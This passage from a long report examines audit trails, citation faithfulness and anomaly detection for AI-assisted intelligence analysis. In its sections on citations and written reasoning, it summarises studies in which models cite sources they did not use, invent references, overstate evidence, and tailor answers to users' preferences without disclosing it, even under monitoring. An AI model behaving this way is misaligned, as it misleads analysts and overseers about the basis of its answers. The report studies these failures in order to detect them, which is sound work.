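| Transcription | Speech software | T1, the text in the original language | Software version |
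| Translation | Translation model | E1, English text containing "missiles" | Model version; a mark of uncertainty on that word |
| Triage | Ranking model | Low priority for E1 | Score and the threshold for urgent review |
| Search | Analyst, using an assistant | Ten passages, with E1 in eighth place | Query, index version, the next 90 results |
| Drafting | Language model | D1: "Missiles have arrived at the port." | Prompt, settings, labels of the ten passages |
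| Editing | Analyst | D2: "One intercepted message reports that missiles have arrived at the port." | Both wordings and the reason for the change |
| Approval | Supervisor | Finished product containing D2 | Name, time, version approved |

A reviewer can start with the sentence and work back through D1, E1 and T1 to the recording, R1. A linguist who listens to it might recognise the dockworkers' nickname for a refrigeration unit. In that case, the translation model got the word wrong but marked it as uncertain, and the search assistant dropped that mark by passing only the English text to the language model.

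The agency can also follow the same links forward. Once it knows that E1 is wrong, it can find and correct every other draft, summary and product that used it. Without the links, it would have to search for the word "missiles", which would miss any paraphrases.

The table also shows that the language model introduced the overstatement by presenting a claim from one message as fact, and that the analyst corrected the text to say only that one message had reported it. If the agency stored only the final text, there would be no record of the correction, and nobody could count how often the model makes this mistake.

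### Making tampering visible

An audit trail is most useful when something has gone wrong, which is also when someone may want to change it. For example, an official whose office ignored a true warning might want to change the triage score recorded for it. Most protections against tampering use a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint of fixed length. Changing a single comma produces a different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct two different texts with the same fingerprint.

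A hash chain ties each entry to all the earlier ones:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

H is the hash function, h(i) is the fingerprint stored with entry i, and h(i−1) is the previous entry's fingerprint. If the official changes the triage score in the fourth entry, the fourth fingerprint no longer matches. If the official then recomputes the fourth fingerprint, the fifth no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. An auditor who recalculates the fingerprints from the beginning will find the first mismatch.

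This does not stop an official who controls the whole log, because that person can recompute every fingerprint after the change, or cut off the last entries and leave a shorter chain that looks valid. Keeping copies of recent fingerprints where the official cannot reach them makes such changes detectable. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, by Crosby and Wallach, describes a system for logs whose keeper cannot be trusted. After each new event, the keeper must publish a signed fingerprint that covers the log so far, and auditors later demand proof that the log still agrees with it. The design needs at least one honest auditor, and tampering will go undetected if auditors do not examine the log.

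To check an entry in a plain chain, an auditor may have to go through every entry between it and a trusted fingerprint. A Merkle tree makes this much faster. Suppose the log has four entries, A, B, C and D. The software hashes each one, then hashes the fingerprints of A and B together and those of C and D together, and combines the two results into a single fingerprint called the root. To prove that C is in the log, the keeper supplies D's fingerprint and the combined fingerprint of A and B. The auditor hashes C, combines the result first with D's fingerprint and then with the combined fingerprint of A and B, and checks that the final value equals the root.

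The proof for a log of four entries needs two extra hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries therefore needs 20. With the common SHA-256 function, whose fingerprints are 32 bytes long, that proof takes up 640 bytes. Crosby and Wallach compared the two methods for a log of 80 million events. Proving that a randomly chosen event was present might take 800 megabytes of data with a hash chain, but 3 kilobytes with their tree.

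Public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity have the same structure. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies how anyone can check that a certificate is in a log and that a newer version of the log contains everything in an older one. For a log of 1,048,576 entries, the second check needs at most 21 hashes. The paper also warns that a dishonest log could show different versions of itself to different people. The same could happen if an intelligence agency gave one root to its inspector general and another to a congressional committee, so the two would need to compare the roots they received.

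None of this shows that an entry is true. Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious user could insert garbage, which the log would preserve unchanged. The false translation of the port message would pass every check, because the fingerprint can confirm that the word "missiles" has not been altered but not that the dockworkers meant it. The checks also cannot detect an event that nobody logged. If an analyst reads the message on a colleague's screen and decides to ignore it, there is no entry to verify. An agency can catch some missing entries, but not all, by having separate systems log the same event and checking, for example, that the search server's count of queries matches the assistant's.

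Developers of AI systems have been slow to adopt even the basic protections. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works on tracing AI agents and found no mention of tamper-evidence or signatures in the descriptions of the tracing systems they compared. Their curated sample was not exhaustive, so systems with these protections may exist elsewhere. Still, a reviewer who receives a log from an ordinary tracing tool is probably trusting whoever had custody of the log.

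### An audit trail built for language models

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) combines many of these elements in a three-layer design. In the capture layer, small pieces of code attached to existing software report important events, such as a training run, a change of settings or a request to the model. The storage layer adds each event to a log that permits additions but no changes. In the use layer, auditors verify the log, filter it and export the parts they need.

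Every event has the same core fields, including an identifier, a time, the system and person involved, the type of event, the model, the dataset, the deployment (a particular installation in use) and the two fingerprints that link it to the chain. An organisation can add stricter rules, such as rejecting a record that a model has gone into service unless an approval already exists.

Unusually, the design records managers' decisions in the same log as technical events. The entry for each approval, waiver or formal statement of compliance includes the name of the person responsible, the reasons and any limits. If an agency waived a safeguard for the translation model in March and the port message arrived in April, a reviewer would see both in a single timeline. According to Ojewale and colleagues, in many current deployments of language models this information is spread across configuration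 files, tracking tools and emails.

They also wrote a small open-source Python library to show that the design works. It records training with a few added lines of code, logs requests to a model in service, and includes a command-line tool that prompts managers for their reasons when they approve or waive something. The log is a text file with one event per line. Its hash chain uses SHA-256 and starts from the fixed value "GENESIS", and a checking function reports how many events it checked and where the first mismatch occurred. Signatures, which the full design recommends for stronger protection, would help against the official who rewrites everything, because a plain SHA-256 chain involves no secret and anyone can recompute it.

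An intelligence agency would have to extend this considerably. The library covers a model's history well, but for each request it stores mainly fingerprints of the question and answer, the response time and perhaps a short preview. A fingerprint can confirm that a surviving copy of an answer is genuine, but nobody can recover a lost answer from it. The agency would need to store the full text separately, along with the list of passages the model received. Ojewale and colleagues leave it to later research to determine whether auditors can make good use of such trails and whether having one changes how people behave.

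### What training erases

The steps in the port example leave separate records because each system hands a document to the next. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 95 publications, explains that training a language model instead turns documents into numerical parameters, which by default contain no links back to the data.

This matters if an agency trains a model on its own past reports, which some may want to do to teach it the house style and the background to each subject. Suppose the model then writes that the port has never handled weapons. The claim might come from a careful study, from a sentence that forty reports copied from one another, or from no source. The analyst cannot check how old the information is, what handling restrictions apply to it, or whether the reports had independent sources.

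Withdrawing a bad report also becomes much harder once a model has been trained on it. When an agency learns that a source such as "Curveball" invented his story, it can remove his reports from a search index in an afternoon and look up every product that cited them. But Hohensinner and colleagues found no general method for erasing particular data from a trained model. The agency may have to retrain the model without those reports, which it can do only if it kept a list of the training data.

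Hohensinner and colleagues divide attempts to recover the link between a model's answer and its source into two groups. Provenance-preserving methods keep the link throughout, as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) can. Provenance-inferring methods look for a supporting source after the model has answered. Hohensinner and colleagues point out that these methods do not trace the answer, because they find a document that could justify it rather than the one it came from. For an analyst, this can create false corroboration. For example, if a model repeats a claim it absorbed from a discredited report and the search finds a newspaper article that repeated the same claim, the reader sees a public source instead of the discredited report.

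Some researchers are working on the harder problem of tracing a trained model's predictions to individual training examples. One method in the survey passes a language model's internal representations to simpler, more transparent models whose decisions can be traced to particular examples. It handles predictions such as classifications, which is very different from tracing a paragraph of analysis.

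For now, it is safer to have the model take facts about the case from documents it retrieves, and rely on its training only for language and general knowledge. An agency cannot fully enforce this, because the model can still draw on anything it learned in training. But the agency can at least log the version of the training dataset used for each model, so that a reviewer can tell whether a discredited report could have influenced the model's output.

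Training data is harder to trace when it includes the output of other models. If a supplier trained its model partly on text from another company's model, the agency can list that text but doesn't know which documents that other model learned from.

### What logging costs, and some replies

A large organisation that logs every event will produce millions of records, but storing them is probably the smaller difficulty. In 2009, Crosby and Wallach's logging system processed 1,750 events a second on one processor core, or about 150 million a day, and 10,500 a second when they moved signing elsewhere. Its tree structure also lets an agency delete old events under agreed rules and prove that it deleted nothing else. To save space, the agency could store each passage once and refer to it by its fingerprint whenever a prompt includes it.

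Reviewers have limited time, and Ojewale and colleagues expect them to need tools that summarise the log and point out anomalies. These tools could have the same weakness they are meant to expose, because a filter that looks for familiar kinds of failure may miss an unfamiliar one. Reviewers should therefore be able to open the underlying records and examine some that the filter did not select.

Secrecy is a more serious objection, because a foreign service could learn a lot from a stolen log. Ojewale and colleagues suggest keeping only fingerprints and redacted summaries in the main trail, with pointers to fuller records under stricter access. This reduces the damage from a theft, but the times and channels alone might still reveal that the agency listens to the port. A thief can also check a guess at the wording of a short message by hashing the guess and comparing it with the plain fingerprint.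 Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this as long as the key is stored elsewhere.

Encryption and access controls would have to provide most of the remaining protection, and neither Crosby and Wallach nor the Python library covers them. An agency has to decide how much detail is worth the risk. A sensible compromise might be to keep the full text of material behind finished products, and a less detailed record of everything else for a shorter time. The drawback is that an ignored warning would get only the less detailed record, so the agency should still keep that record long enough for an event to prove the warning right.

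Compartments, which restrict especially sensitive material to named people, can prevent a reviewer from seeing the whole chain. Intelligence Community rules in ICD 504 allow agencies to keep a separate catalogue for data exempt from discovery by other agencies. A reviewer tracing the sentence about the port might reach a locked entry and be unable to go further.

Ojewale and colleagues propose signed pointers for companies that cannot share their raw logs, and agencies could adapt the idea. The office that holds the compartment would publish a signed reference to the hidden entry, along with its fingerprint and a few harmless fields. The reviewer could then confirm, without reading the entry, that it exists and that nobody has altered it since the reference was published. But this would not show whether the hidden report supports the sentence, or whether two locked entries lead to the same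 dockworker.

A shared code for each original source would help with the second problem, because matching codes would expose circular reporting without revealing a name. However, a reader who sees the match learns that two offices rely on one person, which may also be secret. For important judgments, there is no good substitute for a small group of reviewers with access to every compartment involved.

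Compartments also affect what an assistant can find. Hohensinner and colleagues describe a RAG system for hospitals that keeps several indexes under different access rules and searches only those the user may read. On such a system, two analysts could ask the same question about the port and get different answers, each correct given what that analyst was allowed to see. A reviewer can explain the difference only if the trail includes each analyst's access rights at the time.

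The last drawback is that audit trails can expose analysts to scrutiny. A trail detailed enough to explain a judgment also shows how long an analyst spent on a report, which ideas they tried and dropped, and how often a supervisor corrected the work. Analysts who expect managers to read this may avoid searching for evidence of an unpopular theory, or may record reasons that look good instead of their real ones. Either would be particularly harmful to the analysis of unusual source items, which often requires spending an afternoon on an idea that is probably wrong.

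Ojewale and colleagues argue that logs should not legitimise the surveillance of workers, and that access to them should be proportionate and logged. An agency could go further by barring managers from using the logs in performance reviews, and by recording decisions and versions but not keystrokes or pauses. Analysts may not believe such promises, since an agency that investigates leaks has an obvious reason to keep detailed records of who read what.

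### Delivering the record itself

The Cipher Brief's contributors propose giving customers the structured record of the reasoning instead of a finished report. Analysts would enter their judgments as data, such as how reliable a source is and how much weight a piece of information deserves, and update them continuously. Customers would query the record through a chat system and get answers suited to their responsibilities.

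The scheme would preserve each judgment exactly as the analyst made it, so that the agency could later score it against events. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. An analyst who gave a 30 per cent chance of missiles at the port would score 0.49 if the missiles were there and 0.09 if they were not. An analyst's average score over many judgments shows whether their probabilities are reliable. Forecasting tournaments had scored probabilities this way for years, so the contributors overstate their case when they say that the scheme makes accuracy measurable for the first time. Their better point is that a structured record could connect a poor score to the source or assumption that caused it.

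They concede that they have no long track record yet and that the design does not by itself make analysts more accurate. They also want the record to capture people's judgments, because they do not consider a model's account of its own reasoning faithful. Scoring will be least informative for rare events, since an analyst may deal with only a few in a career, which is too few to support firm conclusions.

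Unlike a searchable record, a finished report commits the agency to one text that a supervisor has approved and shows a busy reader which details matter. A customer with access to the whole record could pick out a rejected hypothesis that suits a policy, and few customers would have clearance for all the evidence. The agency could avoid some of these problems by producing a short report with links into the record for readers who have the time and the access.

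When the record is continuously updated, a president who asks about the port on Monday and an adviser who asks on Wednesday may get different answers, both accurate on the day. The agency would therefore also have to log each question and answer, along with the version of the record the answer was based on. Otherwise, a later inquiry could not establish what the president had been told.

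## Whether citations and model explanations show the real basis of an answer

An audit trail can accurately record a language model's answer and still contain a false account of where the answer came from. If the search assistant writes "Missiles have arrived at the port" and cites the translated intercept, software can quickly confirm that the intercept exists, and a careful reader can judge whether it supports the sentence. But nobody can tell from the text alone whether the model relied on it.

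Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, use an example to illustrate how a document can support an answer without the model having relied on it. Asked for the capital of Germany, a model answers "Berlin" and cites a document that says so. The citation is correct, but the model may have known the answer from its training and picked the document afterwards because it matched, which they call "post-rationalization". The output looks the same either way. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

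If a cited source supports a sentence, a reader who only wants to know whether the sentence is well founded often doesn't need to know whether the answer relied on that source. Reliance matters when a source turns out to be wrong. If a linguist finds that the port message was about refrigeration units, the agency will correct every product that cites the message, but will miss an answer that relied on it and cited something else.

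### How a system attaches citations

Some systems add citations with a separate search after the model has answered. Like other methods that infer provenance, this search cannot show where the answer came from. Many current RAG systems have the model write the citations itself. The software numbers the retrieved passages, puts them in the prompt and instructs the model to mark its sentences with the numbers. These citations have a better chance of being faithful, but the model still predicts each number as it predicts other text, and nothing in the software ensures that the number refers to the passage that influenced the sentence.

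The model can therefore write a number or an address that matches no source. It can also cite a passage on the right subject that does not contain the claim, combine two passages and cite only one, or answer from its training and cite whichever source looks closest.

### Existence and support

Invented sources are the easiest failure to catch. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked the web addresses cited by ten systems from 2024 and 2025. Depending on the system, 3 to 13 per cent of the addresses were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. These addresses had probably never existed, though a few may have been real because the archive is incomplete. When they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a tool for checking addresses, dead links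 fell below 1 per cent for all three. A smaller model used the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had flagged.

An agency that searches its own files can have software reject any citation that does not match a passage the search returned. Checking whether the passage supports the claim is harder.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on research questions. For the leading commercial models, at least 94 per cent of the links worked and at least 80 per cent led to a page on the right subject, but only 39 to 77 per cent of the claims passed a factual check against the cited page. A reader who opens a link and sees the expected topic could easily accept a claim that the page doesn't support.

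When Onweller and colleagues let the models search more, by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims that passed fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. An AI judge checked the claims, and the software applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. Some failures may therefore involve sentences that the model didn't intend the citation to cover, which would make the scores too low.

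Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, looked for the step at which errors enter in three open-source research systems. In these systems, some AI agents summarise pages or write notes, and another, the orchestrator, assembles the report. Of the sentences that needed a citation, 58.7 per cent had adequate support in the best system, 28.5 per cent in the next and 7.1 per cent in the last. The last system ran on a much smaller model and often cited real sources for invented statistics.

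In the best system, 84.7 per cent of the errors in final reports began with the orchestrator, and most of these were citation mistakes rather than invented content. Extracts from a single page were wrong only 3.8 per cent of the time, but in notes that combined several sources, 70.8 per cent of sampled sentences were faulty. Hirsch and colleagues gave the orchestrator the original extracts instead of the notes. Support rose from 64.5 to 69.7 per cent on a larger set of questions, but each figure has a standard error of about four points, so the gain is uncertain. The change is easy to make, and it would also help with the port message, because a summary can easily drop the message's mark of uncertainty.

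A claim can have support in the cited documents and still be more decisive than they justify. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call this "smoothing" in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. For each main claim in a report, one AI agent collected supporting evidence from all the cited documents, another collected evidence that limited or contradicted the claim, and a judge scored the result from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. Singha Roy and colleagues consider claims scoring 3 or more materially misleading. Across four sets of questions, these made up 25 to 27 per cent of claims for GPT-5.6 Sol, 45 to 54 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85 to 93 per cent for Gemini Deep Research. The exact shares are open to doubt, because a human reader gave a score of 3 or more to only 62 per cent of the claims that the judge had scored that high.

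One cause was that the systems cited documents they had not opened. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19 per cent of the documents it cited and otherwise worked from short search excerpts, while Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2 per cent. Singha Roy and colleagues then supplied the full documents and told the models to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. The share of misleading claims fell from 29 to 12 per cent for Luna and from 61 to 25 per cent for Sonnet 5. Either change alone had a much smaller effect.

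A reviewer with an audit trail can easily check whether the assistant opened the report it cited. If the assistant saw only an excerpt, it could not have taken account of a caveat that the excerpt left out.

When a cited page does not support a claim, another source still may. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) examined answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok and found that 14 to 53 per cent of claims were supported by pages that the system retrieved but never cited. A reviewer should check the other retrieved passages before concluding that the model made the claim up.

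### Citations added after the fact

To test whether an answer relied on the source it cites, researchers have to interfere with the system. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) asked a model who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then copied four words of its answer onto the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead, even though the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

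Wallat and colleagues had invented this test and tried it on Command R+, a large model built for RAG. The model cited the doctored passage in 12 per cent of cases when they planted the words in a random document, and in 57 per cent when they planted them in a document the model had marked as relevant but not cited. They did not run a comparison without the planted words, so it is unclear how many of those citations the planting caused.

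Khan and Bhuyan added a comparison of citations before and after words were planted. They planted the words in retrieved passages that Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, had not cited. On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the citation moved to the passage with the planted words for 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 per cent of claims. On a set based on other web pages, the figure was 2.9 per cent. In another version of the test, they planted words in passages that the model had already cited for a different sentence. The model cited 79 to 90 per cent of these afterwards, but it had cited all of them before, so the high rate does not show that the planted words attracted the citations.

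They also tested three search agents that other developers had made from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully, though the experiment could have missed a change of less than about seven percentage points. There was little reason to expect an improvement, because the rewards did not depend on whether citations were faithful.

On a more charitable reading of these results, a model that cites the doctored passage might be following the instruction to answer from the passages, since the planted words do appear there. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this possibility but did not check by hand how often it applied. Even then, a few matching words can lead a model to cite a passage that does not answer the question.

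van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama-3.1-8B, another small model. They ran each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then copied internal values from one run into the other to see which of them switched the citation on or off. The decision to cite depended heavily on whether a name in the question also appeared in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer itself was not among the strongest influences, which suggests that citing and answering are partly separate processes.

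If larger models work the same way, an assistant could cite any message that mentions the port. Van Dort and Heuss tested one model on short factual questions, so their result is a reason for caution but doesn't show how often this happens.

### The National Security Agency's study

Researchers from the National Security Agency and several partners published a study of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) for intelligence analysts in *AI Collaboration & Partnership* (2025), an issue of the agency's research journal, The Next Wave. They first compared search methods on 120 complex questions and about 11 million web pages, using GPT-4o to judge the resulting summaries. Summaries based on a search by meaning won 56 comparisons, those based on a keyword search won 22, and 42 were ties. GPT-4o tended to favour whichever summary it was shown first, so the researchers counted a win only when it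 picked the same summary in both orders.

They also built two prototypes. One proposes a security classification for each line of a document. It retrieves the relevant classification rules, and they prompted the model to write out its reasoning and cite the guidance it relied on. According to the article, this "ensures document provenance". That claim is too strong, because citations can easily differ from what a model used. An officer can usefully check whether the cited rule justifies the marking, but cannot tell whether the model applied that rule.

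The other prototype answers questions about a large set of documents. It did well when one document held the answer, such as a flight's departure time, but had trouble when the answer depended on several documents. For example, if one document connects person A to person B and another connects B to person C, the model may miss the link between A and C when it reads the documents in separate batches.

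The study's most useful idea for reviewers is a display that compares a summary with its sources. Software extracts the assertions from both, converts them to numbers that represent their meaning, and matches assertions whose numbers are close. Direct matches appear in green and similar statements in purple. Assertions with no apparent source appear in yellow, so an analyst can see where to start checking.

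The display shows whether a source supports the answer, not whether the model relied on it, because it compares the texts after the model has finished. It could also miss a small but important change, such as "attempted to acquire" becoming "acquired", because the two phrases are close in meaning by most numerical measures. An analyst should therefore read the purple matches as carefully as the yellow gaps.

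### Written reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. An agency that filed this text as the explanation for a judgment would have an incomplete record. The model generates both the reasoning and the answer by predicting text, and the written reasoning contains only a small part of the computation behind them. Training that rewards correct answers does not require the reasoning to be complete.

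Since at least 2023, researchers have tested whether a model's reasoning shows the real basis of its answer by planting a hint in the user's question. If the answer moves towards the hint and the reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning has left out something that influenced the answer. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, extended the method to material that arrives through tools, as retrieved documents do. They tested 15 models with publicly available weights, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. Each scenario, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, came with signs of the user's political, ethical or other leanings.

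The models' answers followed the user's preference about half the time. When they did, the reasoning of all 15 models was less likely to mention tailoring the answer if signs of the preference came through a tool than if the same text was in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Disclosure was also less common when a model had to infer the preference from raw emails or browsing history. Warning the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably increase disclosure.

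An intelligence assistant gets most of its material through tools. If it can search the office's email, and a supervisor's messages show he thinks the port is harmless, the draft might favor his view without the reasoning mentioning it. Gema and colleagues used an AI judge to measure what the reasoning disclosed, not whether the reasoning caused the answer. A second judge found higher rates of disclosure for every model but confirmed the main pattern.

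Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, removed articles one at a time from the prompts of a small forecasting model. In 23 per cent of the cases where an article had a large influence, removing it changed the forecast but not the reasoning. In a larger version of the model, the answer was mostly fixed before the reasoning began.

The same experiments show that written reasoning is still useful. When Sarfati and colleagues inserted fabricated evidence, the reasoning hid its influence in only 2.9 per cent of cases. Gema and colleagues found that access to the reasoning helped an older AI monitor, GPT-4o-mini, detect tailored answers wherever the signs came from, but helped the newer GPT-5.6 Luna only when the signs were in the user's message.

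A reviewer can therefore use the reasoning to find leads. If it covers the port message at length, the model almost certainly processed the message, and the reviewer knows what to test next. A missing mention is only weak evidence that the model didn't process the message.

Sarfati and colleagues used probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. When they altered the evidence, the probes tracked changes in the forecast more closely than the written reasoning did (a correlation of 0.57, against 0.22) and predicted the direction of the change 84 per cent of the time. An agency can use probes only if it has access to the model's internal activity, which is a reason to prefer a model it can run on its own computers.

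### The removal test

Agencies can test whether a model relied on a cited passage, without access to the model's internals, by removing or altering the passage and running the request again. Wallat and colleagues reason that if a citation is faithful, changing the relevant information in the source should make the model either change its statement or use other evidence or its own memory.

For the port message, a reviewer could proceed as follows.

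1. Run the original request 20 times with the same passages, and count how often the claim about missiles appears.
2. Replace the cited message with an irrelevant one of similar length, so that the other passages keep their positions, and run the request 20 more times.
3. Restore the message, replace a passage that the answer did not cite, and repeat. This shows how much any change to the prompt disturbs the answer.
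4. Restore everything, change "missiles" to "refrigeration units" in the cited message, and see whether the claim changes to match.

Suppose the claim appears in 19 of the 20 original runs, in 3 of 20 after the reviewer removes the cited message, and in 18 of 20 after the reviewer removes the uncited passage instead. Removing the message lowers the rate by 80 percentage points, compared with 5 for the passage, so the model almost certainly depends on the message for this claim. A single run of each version would be much weaker evidence, because the claim can appear or disappear by chance.

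| Result | Likely meaning | Another possibility |
|---|---|---|
| The claim disappears only without the cited message | The model depends on the message | It needs the message together with another passage |
| The claim survives without the message | The model has another basis for it | A second passage repeats the same report |
| The claim changes to match the altered message | The model uses the content of the message | The new wording draws attention to itself |
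| The claim comes and goes whatever the reviewer changes | The answer is unstable | The reviewer has done too few runs |

Circular reporting can make the second result misleading. If two retrieved reports come from the same dockworker, removing either one may leave the claim intact, and the reviewer could wrongly conclude that neither mattered. The reviewer should remove together all reports that share an origin, which is possible only if the agency has recorded where each report came from.

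A positive result shows that the system depends on the passage under the test conditions. This is strong evidence that the original answer also depended on it, but not proof, because the original run may have differed by chance. The result also does not show that the message is true or that the model understood it correctly, since a model that relied on the mistranslated intercept would pass. The test covers only passages that reached the model, so it cannot show the effect of a document that the search never returned.

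Researchers apply the same idea to written reasoning. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) describes a test for closed models in which researchers blank out one reasoning step at a time and count how often the answer changes. *Project Ariadne* (2026) replaces a step with one that contradicts it and reruns the AI agent from that point. Because the agent generates the later steps afresh, a different answer could result from either the replaced step or chance. Repeated runs without the replacement help to separate the two.

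Reviewers should run these tests on a separate copy of the system, because an altered intercept that entered the real index would be a fabricated report with a genuine identifier.

### Replay and non-repeatable outputs

The same prompt can produce different answers because a language model calculates a probability for each possible next word or part of a word, and the software usually picks one at random using those probabilities. One different word early on can change the rest of the sentence and, if the system runs its own searches, the documents it finds.

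The agency can set the software to always choose the most probable next word, which is called greedy decoding. In Khan and Bhuyan's set-up, a small model with this setting reproduces its answer exactly when given an identical prompt. Large shared services are less predictable. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding can depend on the hardware and on how many other requests the machine is handling at once. When two words are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the software chooses.

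Replaying an answer exactly requires the stored search results and the same prompt, model weights, software and settings. It also requires the same random seed if the software uses random sampling, and hardware that performs the calculations in the same order. An agency that rents a model from a supplier may be unable to meet these conditions, and would then have to rely on the stored output to establish what the analyst saw.

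When a replay matches the record, the reviewer knows that this model, given these inputs, produces this answer. That helps rule out a corrupted or altered log. If the replay does not match, the cause might be tampering, a software update or an ordinary rounding difference.

An exact replay of a model's run reproduces the answer but does not show what the answer was based on. If the model took a claim about missiles from its training and then cited an intercept because both named the same port, the replay will produce the same claim with the same misleading citation. To find out what the answer depended on, a reviewer has to change an input and compare the results.

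## How systems detect unusual inputs

Intelligence agencies collect more than their staff can read, so software has to pick out unusual items for people to examine. Most detectors score each item by how odd it looks and flag it if the score reaches a threshold. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the subject, defines the detection of unfamiliar inputs this way. The scoring method determines what counts as odd, and a lower threshold gives people more flags to review.

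*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two meanings of "unusual". An outlier, such as an exceptionally busy day at a port, differs greatly from most other items but may have arisen in the same way. An out-of-distribution input comes from a different population from the training data, such as a dialect that a translation model's developers never included.

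### How detectors score an item

The simplest score is distance from past data. Suppose a port receives 40 lorries on an average day, with a standard deviation (a measure of the usual spread) of 5. A day with 60 lorries is 4 standard deviations above average, which gives it a z-score of 4. When there are several measurements, the Mahalanobis distance also accounts for how they vary together. It can give a high score to a day with 50 lorries and an empty harbour, even if 50 lorries is normal when three ships are in.

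For text, software can convert each message into numbers that represent its meaning, then measure how far those numbers are from the numbers for earlier messages. The message about missiles at the quiet port would be far from messages about fish and cement but close to messages about naval bases, so its score depends on which past messages the agency chose for the comparison.

An isolation forest measures how easily an item can be separated from the rest. The software picks a measurement at random, such as the number of lorries, and cuts the data in two at a random value. It keeps cutting until the item is alone, then repeats the process with many sets of random cuts and averages the number of cuts. Odd items need fewer cuts because they have few neighbours. The usual score is

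score = 2^(−average cuts / expected cuts)

With samples of 256 items, the expected number of cuts needed to isolate an item is about 10.2. An item that needs an average of 10.2 cuts scores 0.5, and one that needs an average of only 4 scores about 0.76. The method is fast and nobody has to define a normal day, but it can only use the measurements it receives.

Reconstruction error comes from a model that compresses each item and then rebuilds it. Developers train the model on ordinary items, so it learns to rebuild those well. A model trained only on images of lorries and forklifts at the port may rebuild a missile launcher as a blurred lorry, and the difference between the original and rebuilt images becomes the score. A model that is very good at rebuilding images may rebuild the launcher correctly too, so the launcher gets a low score.

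Prediction error is a similar idea for text and activity logs. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) studies detectors that look for workers who misuse their access, for instance by copying confidential files before they leave. The detector is a language model trained on the logs of workers with no recorded misuse. Its score for a day is the average of −log(p) over all the pieces of text in that day's log, where p is the probability the model gave to each piece when predicting what came next.

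Averaging scores across a message can hide a single odd word. If the model gives 99 words a probability of 0.5 each and gives "missiles" a probability of 0.001, the average negative log-probability rises only from 0.69 to 0.76. A detector that used the highest single-word score would flag "missiles", but it would also flag misspelt names.

Other tests use a model the agency already runs for another purpose, such as a classifier that labels objects in images. One kind measures how far the model's internal representation of a new image is from its representations of the training images. Another uses low confidence in the model's answer as a sign that the image is unfamiliar.

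### Conformal p-values

A score of 0.76 from an isolation forest and a reconstruction error of 12 have no common scale. A conformal p-value gives them one by comparing the new item's score with the scores of a reference set of ordinary items that the developers did not use to train the detector:

p = (1 + number of reference items at least as odd) / (n + 1)

Here n is the size of the reference set. Suppose an agency has 999 ordinary messages from the coast, and 4 of them score at least as high as the port message. The p-value is (1 + 4) / 1,000, or 0.005. If the port message came from the same population as the reference messages, there would be at most a 0.5 per cent chance of a p-value this low. The p-value is not the probability that the message is ordinary, and it has no bearing on whether there are missiles at the port.

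The formula works with any scoring method, but *ConfHit* (2026) makes explicit that it assumes the past items and the new one are exchangeable. Their order then carries no information, so the new item was as likely as any other to be the oddest. New transcription software or the start of the fishing season could break this assumption, and ordinary messages might then get very low p-values for weeks. An agency that records software versions in its audit trail can at least see when it needs a new reference set.

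Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only on average over all the reference sets an organisation might have drawn, as Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*. An agency usually has only one reference set, and if it contains too few odd items, the detector will raise too many false alarms for as long as the agency uses that set. Bates and colleagues developed a stricter version that holds for a chosen share of reference sets, such as 90 per cent, though it sometimes detects fewer real outliers.

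P-values calculated from the same reference set also depend slightly on one another. This matters when an analyst combines many of them to test whether a batch contains anything unusual. Bates and colleagues calculated that, with one standard method of combining p-values and three times as many new items as reference items, a test designed to give a false alarm 5 per cent of the time would do so 20.5 per cent of the time.

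### Twenty important items in a million

If an agency flags every item with a p-value of 0.005 or less, about 0.5 per cent of ordinary items will raise a false alarm. Whether that rate is low enough depends on the base rate, which is how common important items are before anyone looks at the evidence. Suppose 1,000,000 items arrive and 20 of them matter. The table compares two thresholds for the same detector, assuming each flag takes five minutes to review.

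| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of important items caught | 95% | 50% |
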